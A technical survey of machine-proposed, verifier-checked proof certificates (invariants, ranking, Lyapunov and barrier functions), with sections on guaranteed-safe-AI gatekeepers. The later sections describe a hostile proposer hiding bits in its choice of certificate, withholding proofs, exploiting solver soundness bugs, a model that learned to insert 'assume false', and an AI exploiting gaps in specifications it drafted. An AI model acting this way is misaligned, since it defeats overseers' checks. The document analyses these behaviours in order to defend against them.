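# Learned Proposers and Sound Verifiers: Machine-Guessed Invariants, Ranking Functions, Lyapunov Functions and Barrier Functions

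## Invariants, ranking functions, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a system meets its specification. The system may be a program, or a physical process that follows a differential equation, such as the flight of a drone under its controller. Testing covers only the executions that somebody has run, whereas a proof must cover every possible execution, and there are usually infinitely many. The standard solution is to find a certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties imply the claim about every execution. A certificate is typically a formula or a function of the system's state, which is the values of all its variables at one moment. Its proof obligations are the logical statements that must hold for it to be valid.

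Certificates tend to be hard to find and easier to check. For decades people wrote them by hand or ran algorithms that search a fixed family of formulas. In newer systems, a neural network or language model (the proposer) guesses the certificate, and a separate program (the verifier) accepts the guess, refutes it or gives no answer. Only the verifier needs to be trustworthy, since it checks every obligation regardless of where the guess came from.

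Most of this work uses four kinds of certificate. Inductive invariants and ranking functions apply to programs, while Lyapunov functions and barrier functions apply mainly to systems whose state changes continuously.

### Invariants and the Hoare rule

Consider a program with one variable, an integer of unbounded size:

```
x = 3;
while (*)
    x = x + 7;
assert x != 700;
```

The star stands for an arbitrary choice to continue or stop, so the loop can run any number of times, and x may end as 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. The assertion is that x never ends as 700. This is true, but no number of test runs would prove it. The example follows one in *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as proposers.

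What settles the matter is an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, and which therefore holds in every reachable state. The rule for using one goes back to 1969 and to Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, who credited the underlying idea to Robert Floyd. In modern notation {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before the code S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. To prove {P} while B do S {Q}, one picks a condition I and discharges three obligations:

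1. Initiation: P implies I.
2. Preservation: {I and B} S {I}. One pass of the loop body, started in any state that satisfies I and the loop condition, ends in a state that satisfies I.
3. Sufficiency: I together with "not B" implies Q.

Hoare's loop rule contained only the second condition, and separate rules about implication covered the other two. Presentations like that of Wei and colleagues combine all three in one rule.

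Another candidate for I is "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7". The star puts no constraint on x, so we can omit B. Initiation holds because 3 leaves remainder 3. Preservation holds because if x = 7k + 3, then x + 7 = 7(k + 1) + 3, which also leaves remainder 3. Sufficiency holds because 700 = 7 × 100 leaves remainder 0, not 3.

The condition "x is positive" is an inductive invariant, but it is too weak. It holds of 3, and adding 7 to a positive number gives a positive number. Sufficiency fails because 700 is also positive, so the invariant does not exclude it. This failure is not evidence against the program, which never reaches 700.

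Another possible candidate is the assertion itself, "x is not 700". It is true in every reachable state and trivially sufficient, but preservation fails at x = 693, since the next value is 700. Although no execution reaches 693, preservation must hold for every state that satisfies the candidate, reachable or not, so a true statement can fail to be inductive. A working candidate must exclude 700, 693, 686 and every other value that leads to 700, while including 3, 10, 17 and all other reachable values.

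The certificate also depends on x having "unbounded size". Hoare distinguished several treatments of overflow, including arithmetic that wraps round to zero. If x is an unsigned 32-bit integer that wraps, the remainder changes at the first wrap because 2³² is not a multiple of 7, so preservation fails. The assertion is then false, because x equals 700 after 3,681,400,639 passes. A certificate is valid for a particular mathematical model of the program, and somebody has to check that the model is right.

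### Ranking functions

Hoare pointed out that his rule for loops cannot show whether a loop ends. His example uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y. It starts with r = x and q = 0, and while y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + yq, and on exit r is less than y, so q and r are the quotient and remainder. If y = 0, the loop runs forever, but the proof is still valid because its conclusion applies only when the loop exits.

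Termination needs a certificate of its own. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, define a ranking function as a function f of the state such that, for every step from a reachable state s to a state s′,

- f(s) ≥ 0, and
- f(s) > f(s′).

The value of f may fall below zero after the last pass. If f takes integer values, the execution must end, because non-negative integers cannot decrease forever. This argument fails for real values, which can decrease forever and stay positive, as in the sequence 1, ½, ¼, …. One remedy is to require a minimum decrease. In the survey *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025), linear ranking functions must decrease by at least 1 at each step.

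A small instance, adapted from that survey, starts with y = 1 and any integer x:

```
while (x >= 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

With f = x, the loop condition gives f ≥ 0 at the start of each pass. Each pass lowers f by y, so the second condition requires y to be positive, which the loop condition does not guarantee. The invariant y ≥ 1 does guarantee it, since it holds at the start and adding 1 to y preserves it. The termination proof therefore has four obligations, two for the invariant and two for the ranking function. Pairing an invariant with a ranking function in this way is common in practice.

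If y may start anywhere, x is no longer a ranking function, because it grows while y is negative. Li and colleagues show that no linear function of x and y works for a nearly identical loop. The pair of functions −y and x does work, because −y falls until y is positive and x falls from then on.

Whether a loop terminates can also depend on the number system. The loop "while x ≥ 0, set x to −2x + 1" terminates for every integer starting value, but if x starts at ⅓, it stays at ⅓ and the loop runs forever.

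### Lyapunov functions

A continuous system has no next state. Its state x is a list of real numbers, and an equation ẋ = f(x) gives the velocity at each point. (This f is the law of motion; it has nothing to do with the ranking function above.) What replaces the single step is a derivative. For a smooth function V of the state, the rate at which V changes along a trajectory is

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x),

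that is, each partial derivative of V times the matching component of the velocity, added up. Mathematicians call it the Lie derivative. It depends only on the point x, so one can compute it without solving the equation, which for most nonlinear systems nobody can do in closed form.

An equilibrium is a point x* where the velocity is zero. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give these conditions for a Lyapunov function V on a region around it:

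- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other point of the region, and
- V̇(x) < 0 at every other point of the region.

Such a function proves that trajectories starting close enough to x* converge to it. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy, because a system that keeps losing energy eventually comes to rest. They also give a weaker version that allows V̇ to be zero away from the equilibrium and proves only that trajectories starting nearby stay nearby.

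For an instance with two variables x and y, take ẋ = −x + y and ẏ = −x − y, whose trajectories spiral in towards the origin. Let V = x² + y². Then

V̇ = 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2x² − 2y²,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. Here V̇ = −2V, so V shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. That would ruin a ranking function. It does no harm to a Lyapunov function, because the claim is convergence and not arrival.

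A verifier usually checks the conditions on a bounded region, and a trajectory may start inside that region and then leave it, where the certificate no longer applies. To show that a particular set of starting points converges, Edwards and colleagues also require the set to fit inside some sublevel set {V ≤ β} on which the conditions hold. Since V decreases along trajectories, a trajectory that starts in this sublevel set cannot leave it.

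### Barrier functions

Often the question is about safety: can the system, started somewhere in an initial set, ever enter an unsafe set? A barrier function B answers it when

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and
- Ḃ(x) < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Edwards and colleagues use these conditions, as do Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. Under these conditions, no trajectory can go from an initial state to an unsafe one, because it would have to take B from at most zero to above zero. At the last moment when B was zero before the trajectory reached the unsafe state, B's rate of change could not be negative, since B would be positive immediately afterwards, but the third condition rules this out.

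Suppose the spiralling system starts somewhere in the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, and every state with x ≥ 3 is unsafe. Let B = x² + y² − 4. B is at most −3 on the initial disc and at least 5 on the unsafe states. On the circle where B = 0, the derivative of B along a trajectory is −2 × 4 = −8, so no trajectory crosses the circle outwards. This barrier is the Lyapunov function minus a constant, and Dawson and colleagues note that every Lyapunov function yields a family of such barriers. The converse fails because the third condition constrains the motion only on the boundary, so a system could oscillate forever inside the circle and still be safe.

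The strict inequality is easy to overlook, but without it an unsafe system can pass all three checks. Suppose a point moves along a line with ẋ = 1, starting at −1, and x ≥ 1 is unsafe. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe set. It is zero only at x = 0, where Ḃ = 3x² = 0. If the condition were "at most zero" instead of "less than zero", B would pass even though the point reaches the unsafe set.

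Published definitions vary, so results from different papers do not always concern the same proof conditions. An older condition, which *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) attributes to Prajna and colleagues, requires the derivative to be at most zero over the whole domain. Covering the whole domain is much more demanding, but it makes a non-strict inequality sufficient. Dawson and colleagues instead bound the derivative everywhere by a quantity that depends on the barrier's value, and they warn that some authors reverse the function's sign.

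A failed search for a barrier does not show that the system is unsafe. Edwards and colleagues write that barriers satisfying the three conditions exist for any safe system, but this requires some further assumption. For example, a system that never moves is safe whenever its initial and unsafe sets are disjoint. On a connected domain, B must be zero somewhere between the two sets, and the third condition fails there because Ḃ is zero everywhere.

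### From all executions to single steps

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the pattern common to all four. A proof rule is a set of algebraic requirements on a function of the state, tied to the system's dynamics and the property to be proved, and a certificate is any function that meets them. Each requirement concerns only one state, or one state and its successor. A general theorem, proved once, shows that meeting the requirements establishes the property for entire executions of any length. Its proof uses induction for invariants, the absence of infinite descent for ranking functions, and continuity arguments for Lyapunov and barrier functions.

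Although there may still be infinitely many states to check, existing software can often decide whether an inequality holds for every state, which is a far simpler kind of statement than "every execution eventually stops".

If an obligation is false, it fails at a single state or a pair of successive states, which serves as a counterexample. For "x is not 700", the counterexample is the step from 693 to 700. For a Lyapunov or barrier candidate, a single point is enough because the derivative there depends only on that point.

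### How solvers and proof kernels check an obligation

Most verifiers in this field rely on a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that takes a formula over integers, reals, bit-vectors or arrays and tries to decide whether any values of the variables make it true. Roughly, the solver treats each arithmetic constraint as a true-or-false symbol, searches for a combination that fits the formula's logical structure, and then uses an arithmetic procedure to test whether the chosen constraints can hold at the same time.

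An obligation has to hold for all states, so the verifier negates it and sets the solver to search for a violation. To check preservation in the running example, the query is whether there is an integer x such that x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and x + 7 does not. The solver can give three answers:

- **unsat**: no such values exist. The search for a violation has failed for good, and the obligation holds in every state.
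- **sat**: such values exist, and the solver normally returns them. They are a counterexample. For the sufficiency of "x is positive", the query "x > 0 and x = 700" is satisfiable, with x = 700.
- **unknown**: the solver has established neither, because it ran out of time or because its methods do not cover formulas of that kind. The obligation may be true or false.

A proof thus rests on the answer unsat. Edwards and colleagues stress that solvers are sound in just this respect: if a satisfying assignment exists, a correctly working solver cannot answer unsat. (For formulas with functions such as sine or the exponential, some solvers answer "delta-sat" in place of sat, which is a weaker statement.) Their illustration is the query whether

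tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2

is negative for any x ≥ 0. The answer is unsat. The expression is in fact a very small neural network, so the same kind of query can check a certificate that is itself a network.

The other main kind of verifier is a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, in which people or programs write proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks each inference against the fixed rules of the logic and does no searching. The work is like checking Hoare's division proof, which has twelve lines that each cite an axiom, a lemma or a rule applied to earlier lines. Checking such a line means comparing patterns of symbols. A proof counts once the kernel has accepted it, however unreliable the tools that produced it. A rejection is less informative than sat, because it shows only that this proof is faulty, and the theorem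 may still be true.

### Why no algorithm finds every certificate

Although checking a proposed invariant or function can be mechanical, no mechanical method can find one in general. Li and colleagues recall that every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function, so an algorithm that could always determine whether one exists would also determine whether any such program terminates, which is impossible. Ben-Amram and colleagues cite a proof that termination from all starting values is undecidable even for programs that have two counters and can only add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero.

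The same limit applies to invariants. A deterministic program with a fixed input and a false assertion at its end is correct exactly when it never halts, because the assertion can fail only if the program reaches it. If every correct program had an invariant in some language whose obligations a solver could always decide, one could solve the halting problem by running such a program while trying every formula of the language in turn. Either the program would halt or some formula would prove that it never does. Since the halting problem is undecidable, every such language lacks an invariant for some correct program.

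Narrower searches are feasible. For a loop with a single path and linear constraints, Ben-Amram and colleagues describe a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a linear ranking function over the rationals whenever one exists. Over the integers, deciding whether one exists is coNP-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. If the loop starts from a restricted set of states, it is not known whether the question is decidable. A loop may also terminate without having a linear ranking function, as the loop in x and y above does when y can start at any value.

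## Why a wrong proposal cannot yield a false proof

No algorithm finds every certificate, so every proposer fails on some problems, and a language model often fails by producing a plausible but wrong formula. The accepted results can still be reliable. The argument for this is short, but its premises must be stated carefully because each can fail in practice.

### The acceptance theorem

Let S be the system, φ the claim about it, and c any candidate certificate. Assume the following:

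1. Fixed claim: the user fixes S and φ before the proposer acts, and the proposer cannot change them.
2. Trusted generation: trusted code computes the proof obligations from S, φ and c. The proposer supplies only c.
3. Sound verifier: whenever the verifier reports that an obligation holds, it does hold.
4. Strict acceptance: the procedure accepts c only if the verifier reports that every obligation holds. A refutation, an "unknown", a timeout and a crash all count as rejection.
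5. Sufficient obligations: for every c, if all the obligations for c hold, then S satisfies φ.

Theorem: if the procedure accepts any candidate, then S satisfies φ.

To prove this, suppose the procedure accepts c. By strict acceptance, the verifier reported that every obligation holds, and since the verifier is sound, every obligation does hold. Trusted code computed these obligations from c and the original S and φ, so together they imply that S satisfies φ.

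This proof doesn't depend on the proposer's accuracy, because its last premise covers every c, whether it came from an expert, a language model or a random number generator. The number of attempts doesn't matter either. If a statistical test wrongly passed 1% of bad candidates, about ten of every thousand submitted would pass. A sound verifier passes none, so one can keep sampling from a proposer that is wrong 99.9% of the time until a candidate passes. The neural certificates that Abate describes depend on this soundness, because the network trains on a finite sample of states, which guarantees nothing about the others. An SMT query then checks the result against the full model.

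For loop invariants, Hoare's rule ensures that the proof obligations are sufficient to prove the claimed property. The non-strict barrier condition is not sufficient to prove safety, since B = x³ met it in an unsafe system, and checking the condition with a sound solver does not fix this.

The theorem applies only when the checker accepts a certificate, so a rejection proves nothing. Rejecting a correct certificate, or counting a timeout as a rejection, reduces the number of results but cannot make any of them false. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a verification system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and the verdict "not certified" carries no claim.

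This division of labour is older than language models. In proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in the 1990s, an untrusted supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, which would attach a short cryptographic certificate to some or all of their proposed actions. The recipient could check the certificate without re-running the agent's computation, and the proposal does not otherwise restrict the agent's design.

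### Two queries and three rules

Quokka, the system of Wei and colleagues, applies the argument to C programs. The user supplies a program P and a target, which is an assertion at some point in P. A language model then proposes a guess q, consisting of a condition and the place where it should hold, typically the head of a loop. The verifier is UAutomizer, an existing tool that can also look for invariants by itself. It answers T (proved), F (refuted) or U (inconclusive), and Quokka sends it two queries in parallel:

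- Does q hold in every execution of P? For this query, Quokka inserts q as an assertion.
- Does the target hold if one assumes q? For this query, Quokka inserts q as an assumption, which halts any execution that violates it.

The guess doesn't have to be inductive. It only has to be true whenever execution reaches that place, and UAutomizer may add whatever else it needs to prove this. Three rules turn the two answers into a result:

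| Is q an invariant? | Does the target hold under q? | Result for the target |
|---|---|---|
| any answer | F | F |
| T | T or U | the answer to the second query |
| F or U | T or U | U |

Wei and colleagues prove that the target holds in P if the result is T and fails in P if the result is F. A result of U implies neither. The result is T only if the verifier has proved q, so the assumption halts no execution of P, and a proof that uses the assumption also holds for P itself. For F, every execution of the program with the assumption is also an execution of P, though possibly cut short, so any violation in it is also a violation in P.

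So the second query can refute the target before anyone knows whether q is true, but it cannot prove the target by itself. An assumption only removes executions, so any violation that remains is real. If none remains, the assumption may have removed one.

Both cases can occur if x starts at 0 instead of 3 in the running example. Then x reaches 700 after 100 passes, and the assertion "x is not 700" is false. If the model guesses x ≤ 700, the guess is wrong because x can go on to 707. But the execution that stops at 700 never violates the guess, so the second query can find that execution and return F, which is correct. If the model guesses x < 700 instead, the assumption halts every execution that reaches 700, and the second query returns T for a false assertion. Only the first query then prevents a false proof. A sound verifier cannot answer T to it, so the result is U.

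In the original program, where x starts at 3 and the assertion is true, three guesses give the following results, provided the verifier settles the easy queries in time:

| Guess at the loop head | Is it an invariant? | Does the target hold under it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 | T | T | T |
| x > 0 | T | T or U | T or U |
| x < 700 | F | T | U |

The weak guess x > 0 removes no executions, so UAutomizer still has its original problem. It may discover the remainder condition itself or run out of time. The false guess x < 700 immediately implies the target, but x can reach 703, so the first query refutes the guess. The result is U even though the target is true.

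The most extreme guess is the condition "false", which no state satisfies. An assumption of "false" at the loop head stops every execution there, so any assertion after the loop holds vacuously. Philipp cites a pipeline in which a model learned to insert this assumption. The guess fails in Quokka because the first query refutes it.

Quokka also screens out guesses that would change a variable, such as "a += 1", to keep the claim fixed. In C, "x = 3" is an assignment that sets x to 3 and counts as true. Suppose Quokka inserted this guess at the loop head of the faulty program that starts at 0. The guess would always pass as an assertion, and as an assumption it would reset x to 3 on every visit, so x would never reach 700. Both queries would return T for a false target, because the verifier's answers would be correct for a program that the proposer had altered.

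### What a hostile proposer can still do

An adversarial proposer can withhold good certificates, leaving the user with fewer proofs and no way to tell sabotage from lack of ability. It can also waste time by submitting candidates whose proof obligations are slow to check. Even a non-adversarial proposer can waste time this way if its guess merely restates the property to be proved, because the first query is then as hard as the original problem. Capping the time per candidate and the number of candidates limits the wasted time.

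Less obviously, a proposer can choose which valid certificate to submit. An invariant stays valid after adding a condition that is always true, so "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" has endless acceptable variants. By choosing among 1,024 of them, a proposer can pass ten bits of information to whoever reads the certificate. A user who only wants to know whether the program is correct can discard the certificate and keep the verdict. But a user who plans to use the proposer's output must keep it, as with a controller proposed together with its Lyapunov function. The verified property still holds, but the proposer determines everything about the controller that the specification leaves open.

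Ammann (2025), in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The proposer can then only give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, she suggests an upper limit on the entropy of the choice, roughly the number of bits it can carry. The uniqueness requirement seems hard to meet in engineering, where many designs usually satisfy the same specification. The specification would need a criterion that singles out one design, such as lowest cost with a rule for ties, and the proposer would have to prove that no other design does better.

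A proposer threatens the theorem itself when it can find faults in the verifier. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts one invalid candidate in a million. A proposer that makes a thousand unrelated bad guesses has about a 0.1% chance of getting one through. But if training rewards the proposer for acceptance, each wrongly accepted candidate makes similar ones more likely, and the one-in-a-million rate no longer holds for the candidates the verifier receives. Philipp notes that z3, a widely used SMT solver, has had dozens of soundness bugs, and that an agent rewarded for passing has a strong incentive to find them. His design therefore has to withstand an agent that behaves like an adversary, whether or not its errors are deliberate.

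The remedy is to apply the theorem a second time, with the solver as the untrusted proposer. The solver must back its answer "unsat" with a certificate, and a much smaller program checks it. Philipp illustrates this with four constraints on two true-or-false variables, here called a and b:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

No assignment satisfies all four constraints. The certificate proves this in two steps. The first adds the constraint "a" and cites constraints 1 and 2, because if a were false, constraint 1 would force b to be true, which would violate constraint 2. The second derives a contradiction from "a" and constraints 3 and 4, because constraint 3 now forces b to be true, which violates constraint 4. The checker only follows the citations and does no searching, which keeps it small enough for people or machines to verify.

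In Philipp's system, AI agents extended z3 to write certificates of this general kind, with further steps for arithmetic and other theories. The checkers certified all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 packages of Rust code, and certification took about as long as the verification itself. Most of the queries came from the system's own checkers, so the result does not show how much of other people's code the format would cover.

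*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes the same development in tools that verify neural networks, which bugs and rounding errors can make unsound and open to exploitation. Researchers first built a proof checker for one such tool, Marabou, based on a classical theorem about systems of linear inequalities. But they wrote the checker in C++, so its code and floating-point arithmetic remained in doubt. A later version uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of its correctness. Each round makes the trusted base smaller but never eliminates it. Philipp's list still includes a proof kernel, compilers, parsers, the part of the verifier that translates Rust code, and the specifications.

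### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of this division of trust. A powerful AI system's outputs would have to pass a check before they could affect the world. The check involves three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the outputs affect their surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier. In the terms of the theorem, the candidate is now a pair consisting of an output and a certificate that it meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be quantitative, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, wrote in a comment on Ammann's reply to critics that the approach is attractive because the AI can perform any computation. A "gatekeeper" checks the proof with little computation and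 blocks any output whose proof fails.

Ammann accepts that the proof concerns the world model, but argues that the model only needs to be sound, not exact. This answers the objection that nobody can prove the model matches the world. A sound over-approximation allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so if no behaviour of the model is unsafe, no behaviour of the real system is. For instance, a model may restrict a temperature only to values below 50, which can be true without being precise.

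A sound model can support a proof even when we don't fully know the system, but the less we know, the more behaviors the model must allow and the less we can prove with it. Suppose we know only that the loop in the running example adds some multiple of 7 to x. A model that allows every multiple is a sound over-approximation, and the remainder invariant still proves the assertion. If we know only that the loop adds some positive whole number, a sound model must allow every such number. It then allows x to reach 700, so no proof exists.

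Critics doubt that there is a useful middle ground for the systems that matter. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the biological modelling that one such proposal calls for to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body. It would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. She concedes that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Her approach replaces an impossible calculation with a very hard one, and it narrows the claim, since a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone. Omohundro prefers to narrow the claim further and verify that a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list. That is far easier,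 but the board that approves the list must then judge what is safe.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and added that the runtime monitoring Ammann recommends would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point seems only half right. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a safer backup when they disagree, so it tests the one assumption that the proof cannot cover. But the need for a monitor shows that the guarantee is conditional, which the name "guaranteed safe" obscures. Ammann herself limits the approach to fields with solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. She also argues that every approach to AI safety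 rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where people can inspect them.

The practical programme has since moved towards software. *Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Its original thesis of early 2024 expressed the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 timely international agreement had become less likely and AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. It now funds teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, under stated threat models and assumptions.

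The revised plan keeps the division between an AI that searches and a small trusted checker, and Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. But she also wants AI to help people write the specifications and world models. The acceptance theorem does not protect against errors in that step, because it takes S and φ as given. An AI can draft a specification with a gap, later submit an output that exploits the gap, and pass every formal check. Philipp's system freezes each specification after review so that the agents cannot alter it, but he points out that a wrong specification can be frozen too. Ammann lists as an open question how far the benefits of AI in this work still depend on the AI being aligned and reliable.

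## How counterexamples guide the proposer

When the verifier refutes a candidate, it returns a counterexample that the proposer can use to make a better guess, although a rejected candidate proves nothing about the system. The standard form of this loop is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), where "inductive" means generalising from examples and is unrelated to its meaning in "inductive invariant".

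### From program sketches to certificates

Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues devised CEGIS in 2006 for program sketching. In this setting, a programmer supplies a reference program and a "sketch", a second program with gaps, and the tool must fill the gaps so that the two programs agree on every input (Jha and Seshia, 2015, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*).

Suppose the reference program computes 5x on 32-bit integers that wrap around, and the sketch is `(x << h) + x`, where h is an unknown shift between 0 and 31. With no data, the proposer may guess h = 0, which gives 2x. The verifier finds that x = 1 yields 2 instead of 5. The next guess must yield 5 for x = 1, so 2ʰ + 1 = 5 and h must be 2. The verifier accepts this guess because 4x + x = 5x for every x.

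The task is to find one h that works for every x. CEGIS replaces "every x" with a short list of inputs, which grows only when a guess fails:

```
data = {}
repeat
    propose a candidate c that is consistent with data
    check every proof obligation for c
    if all hold, accept c
    if one fails, add the counterexample to data
    if the verifier gives no answer, give up or try another c
```

Certificates fit the same pattern, because the task is to find one c whose obligations hold in every state. For example, the proposer might look for a ranking function of the form ax + by for the loop from the first section, which subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y, with y ≥ 1. The guess f = y fails on the step from (5, 1) to (4, 2), where f rises from 1 to 2. Any valid a and b must therefore satisfy 5a + b > 4a + 2b, or a > b. The guess f = x meets this condition and is correct. For a Lyapunov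 candidate, a counterexample is a point where, for example, V̇ is not negative, and every later candidate must have V̇ < 0 there. When the candidate is a neural network, the proposer trains it further on such points instead of solving inequalities.

### Why invariants need three kinds of data

An invariant separates the states it includes from those it excludes, so finding one resembles ordinary classification from labelled examples. Counterexamples to two of the three obligations provide labels. If initiation fails, the counterexample is an initial state that the guess excludes, and the invariant must include it. If sufficiency fails, the counterexample is a bad state that the guess includes, and the invariant must exclude it.

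Preservation fails on a pair of states s → s′ where s satisfies the guess and its successor s′ does not. The guess could be wrong about either state, so the pair shows only that if the invariant contains s, it must also contain s′. Garg, Löding and colleagues (2014) made such implications a third kind of data in *ICE*, which stands for implications, counterexamples and examples.

Here are some possible rounds for the program that starts with x = 3, repeatedly adds 7 and asserts that x is not 700:

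| Guess | Failed obligation | Counterexample | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | sufficiency | 700 | 700 is out |
| false | initiation | 3 | 3 is in |
| x < 700 | preservation | 693 → 700 | if 693 is in, so is 700; hence 693 is out |
| x < 693 | preservation | 686 → 693 | 686 is out |

In the third round the data already exclude 700, so the proposer can infer that 693 is out. But the verifier could equally have returned 696 → 703, which also refutes x < 700. Both of these states are reachable, so the right repair is to let 703 in. The proposer can't yet distinguish this case from one where both states should be out. A verifier that had to label the states would need to find out whether the program can reach 696, which is the kind of question the invariant was supposed to answer. Returning only the implication avoids this problem, and Garg and colleagues call a teacher that does so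 "honest". *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* (Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl, 2022) points out that methods without implications have to run the program forwards and backwards to collect more labelled states.

Labels spread in both directions between a state s and its successor s′. If s is labeled "in", so is s′, and if s′ is labeled "out", so is s. A state is labeled "in" only if real steps lead to it from an initial state, and "out" only if real steps lead from it to a bad state. If a state gets both labels, the program is wrong, because these steps together form an execution that violates the assertion. For example, if the program started at 0 instead of 3, the label "out" could spread back from 700 through 693, 686 and so on to 0, which would also be labeled "in" as an initial state.

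The data also fit more than one guess. After the third round, the invariant must include 3 and exclude 693 and 700. The tests "x < 693" and "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" both do this, but the first leads to another failure and the second is the invariant we want. The choice depends on how the proposer ranks the guesses that fit the data, so this is where a good proposer is useful.

### Decision trees

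In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues adapted decision-tree learning, a classical machine-learning method, to this kind of data. A decision tree classifies a state by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether x ≤ 5, and each path ends in a leaf marked "in" or "out". To turn the tree into a formula, one joins the test results along each path to an "in" leaf with "and", then joins the paths with "or".

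The algorithm builds the tree from the top. Bouajjani and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Put all the states in the data at the root. Some are in, some are out, and some occur only in implications and have no label yet.
2. If a node contains no state that is out, make it an "in" leaf, label its undecided states "in", and propagate these labels along the implications. Do the reverse if it contains no state that is in.
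3. Otherwise choose a question, split the states by their answers, and repeat on each part. The algorithm prefers questions that separate "in" from "out" well, and it penalises those that separate the two ends of an implication.

The decision tree must satisfy every label and implication exactly, whereas ordinary decision trees may misclassify a few examples. States with the same answers to all the available questions always reach the same leaf, so before building the tree, the algorithm adds implications in both directions between such states and propagates the labels. If this produces a contradiction, the algorithm needs more questions.

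Where the questions come from matters a great deal. The original method enumerated constraints such as x + y ≤ c for all c up to some bound, and raised the bound whenever these were not enough. Bouajjani and colleagues derive the questions from the data instead. They start with each "in" state as a region of its own and merge regions into larger convex ones as long as no "out" state gets inside. The boundaries of the resulting regions become the questions. They illustrate this with the following program:

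```
j = 2; k = 0;
while (true) {
    if (t == 0) j = j + 4;
    else { j = j + 2; k = k + 1; }
    assert k == 0 || j == 2*k + 2;
}
```

After four failed guesses, the states (j, k, t) = (2, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1) are labelled inside the invariant and (5, 1, 0) is labelled outside. The merged region has the boundaries j = 2k + 2, j ≥ 2 and j ≤ 4. The equation alone separates the data, so the tree's next guess is j = 2k + 2 without the bounds. If the proposer had submitted the whole region, the guess would have failed on the step to (6, 2, 1). Enlarging the region to include that state would have led to a failure on the next step, and so on without end. The guess j = 2k + 2 is still wrong, because (2, 0, 0) satisfies it but leads to (6, 0, 0), which does not. One invariant that works is "t = 0 and k = 0, or t ≠ 0 and j = 2k + 2", which a tree can express by branching on t.

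This method solved significantly more problems from a 2019 synthesis competition than the paper's version of the original decision-tree method. It also solved more than LoopInvGen, CVC4 and Spacer, three established tools.

### Function calls and threads

In programs with function calls or several threads, one obligation may involve several unknown formulas, so implications are not enough. Suppose a piece of code calls a function, and the proposer has to guess both the code's annotations and what the function guarantees about its result. A failed check then has the form "if state p satisfies the first annotation and state q satisfies the function's guarantee, then state r must satisfy the second annotation". This is a Horn clause, a statement with any number of such premises and at most one conclusion. *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues,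 2017) extends the decision-tree method to Horn clauses.

In one example, one thread adds 1 to x when x < y while another adds 3 to y. The claim is that x ≤ y once both have finished. The proof needs five formulas for points in each thread and one for each thread that limits how it may interfere with the other, twelve in total. If all twelve start as "true", the verifier can return x = 2, y = 1, a state that satisfies both threads' final formulas but violates the claim. At least one of the two final formulas must exclude this state, but the counterexample doesn't determine which.

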